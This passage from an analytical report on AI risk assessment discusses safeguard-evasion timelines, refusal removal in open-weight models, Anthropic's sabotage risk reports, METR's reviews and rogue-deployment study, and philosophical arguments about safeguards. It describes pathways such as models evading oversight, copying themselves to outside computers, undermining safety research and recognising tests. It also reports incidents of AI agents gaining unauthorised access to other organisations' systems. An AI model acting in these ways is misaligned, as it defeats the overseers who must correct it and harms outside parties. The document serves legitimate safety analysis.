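The hypothetical developer therefore follows three rules. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing after release, with red-team members who may spend months on the task and can look for attacks that other people have shared. If it estimates that the risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The developer has to act on a forecast because the risk could keep rising while it prepares a fix.

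Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month limit by simulating what would happen if all the safeguards suddenly stopped working and the developer couldn't repair them. The risk rose gradually because people still needed time to finish their attempts. With the values the researchers had chosen, it took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that restricted access after a month would have acted in time.

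The month is arbitrary, and the result depends on the harm being slow to carry out. In the invented example, someone who started on the day the safeguards collapsed would need ten weeks, but people already partway through would finish sooner, so the developer would have less than ten weeks to respond. If a working evasion let someone cause great harm within days, a month would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also expect the method to work poorly when there are many routes to the harm, because a set of test requests is then unlikely to represent them all.

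### Attackers who go elsewhere

People who give up on a well-protected system may still attempt the attack with a less protected one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of defeating safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between leading models.

Suppose that in the example an open-weight model is also available. It is slightly less capable, so the work takes 14 weeks instead of 10, but its safeguards don't slow anyone down. If the 30 people who give up between weeks 10 and 20 do so at an even rate, 38 of the original 100 would persist for 14 weeks. They would have no reason to spend 20 weeks on the protected system, so they would use the open-weight model and cause 3.8 harmful events a year. The developer of the protected system could truthfully say that its safeguards cut the harm done with its own product from 5 events a year to none.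 But the total would fall by only 1.2 events a year, compared with 3 if the open-weight model did not exist.

If the "no assistant" baseline in the uplift model includes the open-weight model, the protected system's marginal risk is zero. But 3.8 events a year still happen, and lowering that number depends on what other developers do.

Attackers also differ in how quickly they find substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated adversaries, who can pursue other routes to a similar capability, with opportunists, who mostly use what is easy to get. In Commey's model, the chance that an attacker still has no adequate substitute after *t* years is *e^(−λt)*, where *λ* is the rate at which attackers of that type find one. The baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year. If that were right, 39% would still lack a substitute after one year and 15%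 after two, so withholding a model from them would soon lose most of its effect. For opportunists the rate may be close to zero, in which case withholding the model would keep nearly all its effect.

Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Commey's model is about withholding AI models from the public, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards on a hosted model. It also includes a downside of restrictions that the uplift model leaves out. Restrictions can delay defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, for longer than sophisticated attackers, because defenders may take longer to find a substitute (about 1.4 years on average in the baseline, against 1.05 for sophisticated attackers).

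In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on AI-enabled terrorism, an exercise that starts from a hypothetical major attack and works back to its likely causes. An attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the pre-mortem, says he expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that uses all the known safeguards on a closed model can make it very secure, though not perfectly so. If he is right, further improvements to the best-protected systems would do little to prevent the attack that the pre-mortem describes.

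Casper says open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones. He thought an open-weight model might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, good safeguards on closed models delay access to a dangerous ability by roughly half a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that the newest models can find.

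There is little evidence that attackers switch. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which three in five of more than 130 models failed a safety standard. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had over 29,000 entries advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Yet apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

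This may mean that people substitute less readily than the example assumes, or that attackers haven't needed to leave the closed models, which are more capable and often helpful enough. The record is also lopsided, because companies can detect and report misuse of their own services, while nobody logs what people do with a downloaded model on a private computer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms, which would leave them free to move between closed and open models.

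Measures outside the AI system avoid the problem because they work whichever model the attacker chose. Clymer and colleagues show how to include them. Hardening critical infrastructure, for example, lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm each success causes, but doesn't change how long evasion takes. If such a measure halved the chance that a finished attempt succeeds, the 3.8 events in the example would fall to 1.9.

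### Assuming that the safeguards are gone

For an open-weight model, a developer can skip estimating how long evasion would take and assume that attackers will remove every safeguard. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe making a version of the model that almost never refused, then training it to be as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They were imitating an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch.

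Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability, and with three open-weight models from other developers. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, though it scored one point higher on one biology test. In biology, it generally beat the other open-weight models by small margins. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what was already possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

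The comparison has an advantage over the uplift model. If a new model can do no more than one that people can already download, it adds little risk, no matter how many attackers there are or how long they persist. The team did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The test also gave evidence about a safeguard that users can't simply switch off. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss. o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut, did about as well on the biology tests, so the cut seems to have achieved little.

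A worst-case test gives an upper bound only if no attacker does better than the testers. Released weights stay in circulation for years, and someone may later use a training method or tools that OpenAI did not have in 2025. The bound also applies to test scores, mostly from harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured its model against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own framework and without outside oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. In the invented example, five successive open-weight releases could each cut the work by four weeks, reducing it from 30 weeks to 10 in total. Each release would add at most 1.2 harmful events a year, but together they would raise the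 annual total from 1 to 5.

### Guessing who the attackers are

The number of attackers is hard to know, but an error in it doesn't change how safeguards rank against each other. The uplift model multiplies all the harm by this number, so the safeguards in the example prevent three quarters of the added harm whether 10 or 1,000 people a year make an attempt. An error can, however, put the total harm on the wrong side of a limit. If a regulator tolerates 0.1 added events a year, the safeguarded system just meets that limit with 10 attempts a year, but with 100 it adds 1 event, ten times the limit.

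Errors about persistence affect both kinds of decision. If 45 people rather than 20 would carry on for 20 weeks, the same ten-week delay leaves 4.5 events a year and prevents only an eighth of the added harm. People serious enough to spend ten weeks on a mass-casualty attack would plausibly spend twenty, and developers have no good way to find out. The Frontier Model Forum describes surveys and forecasting exercises in which experts estimate attackers' resources and willingness to spend time on evasion, but those experts have few cases to learn from.

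Many AI developers have not said what kind of attacker they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies of twelve developers and found that some describe no attacker, while others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people without defining the terms. Magic's policy, one of the more specific, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Zhang suggests that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test anything. Without those details, nobody can say whether a realistic test should allow five attempts or a hundred.

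Some real attackers are very different from the lone novice in the safety case. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using the major AI systems in the group's operations since 2023. According to the article, these uses have not yet led to the kind of mass-casualty attacks AI companies fear most. But an organisation like this can persist for years, and once one member finds a way past a safeguard, the others can use it too. The uplift model doesn't account for this sharing, because it treats every attempt as independent.

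Clymer and colleagues try to make the hired testers at least as good as the novices they stand in for. The developer recruits people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the other testers. Testers should hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. They can attempt the requests in any order, which real attackers usually can't, and they get at least as much information and access as an attacker would. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers already give testers equal or greater access than they expect attackers to have.

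These precautions make it likely that a typical tester is better than a typical novice. But a small paid team may still miss something that one of thousands of users finds by luck, and limited testing can't rule out a rare failure. The spread of evasion times also matters, not just the average. If half the attackers in the example needed 2 weeks to evade the safeguards and the other half needed 18, the average would still be 10 weeks, but 2.8 harmful events would get through each year instead of 2. The uplift model therefore uses the whole distribution of evasion times, including the quickest testers' results.

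A developer who is unsure of the inputs can choose pessimistic values for all of them. Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious estimate may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They call their own estimate a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

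## The case for a structured argument and a rating in words

Scenario models and the uplift model both start from people who want to do harm. Researchers can estimate roughly how many such people there are and hire testers to imitate them. This approach works badly when the danger comes from a misaligned AI model, meaning one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend and would not accept. Misaligned models have caused no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and testers cannot imitate motives that a model may or may not have. Most of the evidence is the model's own behaviour, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

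Some developers therefore rate the risk in words and argue for that rating, instead of calculating a number. They break a conclusion such as "the risk is low" into smaller claims and give evidence for each one. A critic can then dispute a single claim and see how much of the case depends on it.

The AI company Anthropic has published several such arguments about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February (2026) gave nearly the same rating to the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The *Risk Report* for August (2026), which covers the more capable Claude Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2 that the company uses only internally, raised the rating to "low".

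### How Anthropic divides the risk

The August argument concerns catastrophic harm from a model that has real power inside an organisation, such as permission to write important code or run safety experiments. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm. A model might hold back effort on safety research or undermine it. It might plant something in code or training data to help a later misaligned model. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed on the company's own. It might also undermine research at another AI developer or decisions in a major government.

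Anthropic first sets aside two parts of the total. One is harm through any pathway missing from the list, and the other is misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It divides what remains into three kinds:

- Known misalignment is any form that the company has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it.
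- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in situations narrow enough for the company to have missed them.

For each kind,

*risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated*

The last factor does the work of the failure probabilities in the invented example, but Anthropic puts words where the example has numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction left unmitigated |
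|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because the company has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, taken together with expected harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

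The division covers every case by definition, since any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts it on those grounds but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also thinks the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is in the wrong place. A model might behave badly only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. This would count as context-dependent misalignment but could be at least as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

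### The claims that matter most

Claim 1 does not appear in the table, but most of the claims in the table depend on it. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the oversight used to evaluate and control them. Its evidence is that the models are poor at complex reasoning they don't write down, at leaving things out of the reasoning they do write down, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when it would go unnoticed. If that is right, a seriously misaligned model would probably have shown signs of it by now, so the lack of any is reassuring. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

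A search that finds no sign of severe misalignment can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how good the model is at hiding it. For illustration, suppose an assessor starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a thorough search then finds nothing. If the search would have caught 90% of such cases, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would have caught half, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it would have caught a tenth, to about 9%.

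Four arguments support Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the results were not subtle. The training that produced Mythos 5 and Model 2 seems unlikely to have caused a problem that never showed during training. Finally, the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model's behaviour, provided many opportunities to detect such misalignment. Anthropic says it has become less sure of the inference from deliberately misaligned models since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

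The case for Claim 4 is similar but weaker, because behaviour that appears only in rare situations leaves less evidence. Anthropic adds that current models would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways and aren't capable enough yet, though this reason weakens with each new model.

Claim 5 is about mitigation. For most reversible harm that would start inside the company, the argument is that a misaligned model would need several attempts, some would happen where the company is watching, and the company would notice at least one and act in time. thezvi is sceptical, partly because the company already sees and tolerates milder misbehaviour, and an early attempt at something serious might look just like it.

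Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides some evidence of how quickly the company notices problems with its models' behaviour. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some relevant records, and a fourth case, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This supports Claim 1, because it shows that Anthropic can find such behaviour when it searches thoroughly enough. But Claim 5 also requires Anthropic to notice in time, and one case took about seven months to find. Anthropic had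 not yet assessed a further incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. thezvi rejects even this, arguing that if the company had missed something so widespread, its understanding of its own models would be badly wrong, and there would be little reason to trust safeguards based on that understanding.

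He also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and designed its precautions with them in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence of how well it would handle a pathway it hadn't anticipated. He compares this to testing a system on the examples it was trained on. The August argument covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes, and he thinks most of the damage in the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

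### From "very low" to "low"

If Anthropic's claims are right, the risk through the eight pathways is very low. The company rated it "low" instead because it had become less certain of the claims. Uncertainty raises the estimate because a risk near zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it is wrong, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. The average risk is then about 1 in 900, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

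The downgrade was not strictly needed for the overall verdict. Thezvi points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources. He agrees with "low" anyway, and says he would have chosen it even if he had accepted every claim.

The two 2026 reports also rate slightly different things. In February, Anthropic defined sabotage to include harm that a model caused inadvertently, and mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August definition is narrower, yet the rating went up. Readers who treat the two ratings as points on one scale will probably underestimate how much the company's view of its models changed.

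In the February report, Anthropic considers marginal risk, meaning what its own systems add to the danger from other developers' systems. It also considers how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. It has usually agreed with the rating but found fault with the reasoning.

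METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is sensible to use, but a developer doesn't have it when it decides whether to release the model.

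The METR reviewers relied on Anthropic's account, including passages that the company had cut from the public version, and on METR's own measurements of the software tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete.

METR was harsher about another part of the February *Risk Report*, on the danger that AI could automate research and development and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and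 the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rely on structured arguments. Anthropic's rating was right, as far as METR could tell, but its published argument did not establish this. With a stronger model, an argument of the same quality could have supported the same rating even though the rating was wrong.

For August, METR reviewed the misalignment argument and the argument about automated research separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes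 METR's verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

METR, which reviewed the research section, had much more access, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters even though both call the risk low, because a company that has passed a warning threshold has less time to prepare than one still approaching it.

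An outside review can test the reasoning, but it can't easily catch a factual mistake that the company hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month lapse of this kind. It also reports that a February verdict was downgraded in August.

### Words against numbers

People who prefer words worry about false precision. A figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement even when it is a guess, and people who quote it tend to drop the range that came with it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by veterans of disputes about nuclear power and climate change, urges readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims (p(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Readers can do that more easily with an argument laid out claim by claim than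 with a single percentage. For misalignment, a percentage would also hide the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows how well the tests work.

Ratings in words can also hide disagreement, however. Anthropic's formula multiplies its terms, and words can't be multiplied. For known misalignment, the expected harm and the fraction left unmitigated are both rated "low". If "low" means a tenth, the two together reduce the risk to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. If it means a hundredth, they reduce it to one ten-thousandth. Two readers could therefore agree with every entry in the table and never discover that their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100.

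The harm Anthropic describes is large enough for such a gap to matter. In February it described sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. Suppose the sabotage raised it from 2% to 3%. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of such sabotage would then add 1 in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance would add 1 in a million. Many people would call both chances of sabotage "very low" but might well accept only the smaller one.

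The February ratings also show how hard it is to rank risks described in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons it chose "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". "Very low" is presumably the smallest of these, but the company may have left out a qualification. The last rating combines how large the risk is with how much the company knows about it, and a reader can't tell how the uncertainty affected the choice of "low".

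Anthropic then concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". A reader who disagrees can't tell whether the company puts the risk lower than the reader does or puts the benefits higher.

In the invented example, a developer could honestly describe the residual risk as "low" both with full coverage and with the gap that makes the risk nine times larger. That word would be enough for a press release, but a regulator whose limit lies between the two levels could not tell from it whether the risk was within the limit.

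A developer could keep the words and define each one as a range of probabilities. If "low" meant between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over a stated period, readers would know roughly what risk they were agreeing to and would be unlikely to mistake the rating for a measurement. The ranges would be wide, and a developer that still didn't know which one applied could name two. That would tell readers more than "low" does now.

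METR's own work is open to the same objection. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, to find out whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

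METR gave no probability for any of this. "Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a company would respond very differently to the two. The wording also makes the forecast hard to score. If no rogue deployment comes to light, METR may have been wrong about the motive, or the risk may have been real but the event didn't happen. METR had good reasons to be careful, since it was assessing several companies and had no established method to follow. But its staff had seen models and internal information that few outsiders have, so even a wide probability range from them would have been useful.

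Wording is also easier to soften under pressure than a number. METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also let any company leave the project silently before approving the release of its information. METR still stands by its conclusions. Using a number would not remove that pressure, but it would make drift from one report to the next easier for readers to notice.

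### How confident to be in a chain of claims

Safety engineers have tried to go beyond a bare rating and say how confident people should be in a safety case as a whole. The most direct way is to give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. The results are often disappointing, because an argument can be much weaker than any of its parts.

Anthropic's four-step argument for Claim 5 is a good example. Suppose each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the steps before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. At 80% for each step it falls to 41%, and at 70% to 24%. A reader who judges each step likely may not notice that the conclusion is unlikely.

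For claims that don't form a chain, the chance that all of them are true depends on how they are related. If eight claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, that chance is 43%. If they tend to be true or false together, it could be as high as 90%. If they tend to fail in different circumstances, it could be as low as 20%, because eight separate 10% chances of failure add up to 80%. So even an assessor who is sure of every individual probability may only be able to say that the overall chance is between 20% and 90%.

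Claims can also strengthen each other if they are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Anthropic gives four lines of support for Claim 3. Based on each in turn, it rates pervasive misalignment "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and it combines these into "very unlikely". This is reasonable if each line adds new evidence. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and each line cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. The chance after all four is about 0.3%. But if the four lines are really one observation described in four ways, the odds fall only once, and the chance is nearly 8%.

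The arguments for Claim 3 are partly independent. The argument from how the models were trained depends little on the argument from tests. But the reassuring record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment both rely on Claim 1, because both assume that misalignment would have been visible. If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, adding more evidence that depends on it can't bring the chance that this evidence is misleading below 10%. The most useful new evidence would either test Claim 1 or not depend on it.

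The risk can be low even when confidence in the argument is low. If one of the eight claims is false, this usually removes one reason to think the risk is low, but the model may still be harmless. In its review of the February survey, METR rejected much of the argument but still agreed that the risk was very low. If an assessor reports "43% confidence" without explaining this, people could easily think there is a 57% chance of catastrophe. To turn confidence in the argument into an estimate of risk, the assessor also has to say how large the risk would be if the argument failed. Developers who choose to rate risk in words were hoping to avoid giving that number.

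Other safety engineers avoid the arithmetic and list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. The developer then tries to rule them out one at a time, and confidence grows as more are ruled out. The limitations section of Anthropic's August report contains a similar list of four ways the company might be wrong: its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

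Researchers can use a list like this to decide what to work on next, which they cannot do with a percentage. But the number of remaining doubts is a poor measure of confidence, since one serious doubt can matter more than twenty small ones. thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of one of his objections without changing its conclusion. Anthropic did move the rating from "very low" to "low", but it did not say how much each of the four doubts contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how far the rating should move if one of them turns out to be justified.

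## The case that partial safeguards leave most of the danger or add to it

Developers who rate their risk as low and those who calculate it both assume that a safeguard which stops some harm makes people safer. Two papers by philosophers question this for AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. One argues that several imperfect barriers can still leave a large chance of catastrophe. The other argues that safeguards can raise the expected harm by postponing failure until AI systems are more powerful.

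### Four barriers

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one of these claims is false, and the paper identifies four main ways this could happen.

| Barrier | How it would save humanity | Why it might fail |
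|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of systems of roughly human ability might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Companies and countries gain from continuing, and each expects its rivals to continue |
| Alignment | AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | They may compete with people for resources and resist human control |
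| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that aim to destroy humanity | Every check relies on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch |

"Destroy" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The period considered is a few thousand years, so a ban that held for a century and then collapsed would count as a failure.

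The chance of destruction is the chance that all four barriers fail:

*P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three failed)*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier failures, so the formula doesn't require the barriers to be independent. The result depends heavily on the inputs.

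| Chance that each barrier fails | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | about 6% |
| 90% | about 66% |

If two people differ by a factor of 9 on the chance that each of four barriers fails, they differ by a factor of 6,561 on the chance that all four fail. People who trust some barriers more than others also reach very different answers. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of working, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and a technical plateau 10% gets about a 22% chance that all four fail. Someone who has most faith in a ban, at 30%, and gives the others between 5% and 20%, gets about 48%.

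Cappelen and colleagues conclude only that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, because a much lower estimate requires a lot of confidence in the barriers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus holds. To keep the total risk below 5%, there must be more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither plateau holds. This is a fair challenge to optimists who haven't said which barrier they are relying on, but it isn't evidence that any barrier is weak. Someone with good reasons to give alignment a 90% chance would get a total risk of 2% or less.

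The formula also implies that a small improvement to a weak barrier achieves little. Four barriers that each fail 90% of the time together leave about 66% of the danger. Lowering one barrier's failure rate to 80% reduces that to 58%, whereas the same ten-point reduction in a barrier that fails 20% of the time would halve the total. The three safeguards in the invented example, which fail 20%, 10% and 30% of the time, stop 99.4% of the attempts that meet them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so *AI Survival Stories* must be pessimistic because of its reasons for thinking each barrier weak.

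Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that those reasons are not enough in the case of alignment. Nation states pursue power, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but these facts alone don't show how states would destroy humanity. Anyone who predicts that AI will do so needs to explain how. An AI system may want some power without wanting it above everything else, just as a parent needs money to care for a child but doesn't always serve the child best by seeking more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, and that people may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. They also say they never claimed that alignment was very unlikely to work. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, but even a modest change to one input changes the total proportionally.

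### Barriers missing from the list

Humanity might also survive in a way the list leaves out. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, that keep each other in check. No single system could then destroy humanity, just as no single person can now. An analyst who overlooks a barrier overstates the danger, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. Scenario models tend to give lower bounds, so he suggests using both methods, partly because a lower bound above the upper bound would prove that at least one estimate was wrong.

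Cappelen and colleagues accept the extra barrier and, in principle, the point about upper bounds, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list of ways humanity might survive AI to a host's list of reasons why a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The real reason is usually one the host thought of. But there is less reason to trust their list than the host's, because hosts have seen friends miss many parties and nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

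Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, calculates how much leaving out a barrier could change the estimate. If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of failing, one more like them lowers the chance of destruction from 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four more lower it to about 0.4%. Nobody knows how many unknown barriers exist, so he doubts that any particular figure is justified. He also argues that links between the known barriers raise the estimate, to about 9% if oversight partly relies on aligned AI.

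Even as an upper bound, the result is only as reliable as its inputs. An optimist who gives each of four barriers a 10% chance of failing hasn't shown that the risk is below 0.01%, because all four estimates could be too low.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. Without it she might break a few bones, and with it she might die, so a bystander who knows all this should refuse. Safeguards may do for AI what the chalk does for the climber. The argument has four premises:

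- **Certain failure:** an AI safety failure will happen at some point. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse:** the more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect things to be.
- **Comparison:** the expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safeguards than without them.
- **Common decency:** people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

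Together these premises imply that people shouldn't add the safeguards. They require later failures to be worse on average, but not certainty about how bad a particular failure would be. They don't count against every precaution, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments. Pointing out that safeguards make AI accidents rarer doesn't answer the argument, because rarer accidents mean a later first accident and, on these premises, a worse one.

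Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne treat the conclusion as a puzzle and ask which premise to give up. They examine three responses.

The paper gives three reasons to doubt optimists, who deny that failure is certain and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures depend on "bottlenecks", such as human regulators and physical switches, which can only be made so reliable in practice. Safety also has to be nearly perfect, whereas great power can do damage even when used at random. And if people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect may sometimes exceed its power to harm and sometimes fall behind it, and one period of falling behind would be enough for disaster.

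Supporters of mitigation reject the premise that failures get worse the later they happen. They would limit the damage of a failure, as mats would soften the climber's fall. The paper replies that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that deaths cannot be undone. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures more variable. If harm grows steeply with time, the harm added by later failures would outweigh the harm avoided by earlier ones. But the paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock would let the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall, so the climb might be a good idea after all.

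Holists say that other things matter besides the first failure. A bad failure may teach lessons, AI's benefits may outweigh the harm, or safeguards may prevent smaller disasters even if nobody can prevent a later one. If a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, saving only the village makes the first successful attack a bigger one, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way these later attacks are, and that a good safety record could attract investment and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

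Holism is presented as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the village example is a counterexample to the getting-worse premise. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger but still leaves the world better off. The argument therefore works only where the size of the first failure is a good guide to the total harm.

### Inevitable failure and unlimited harm

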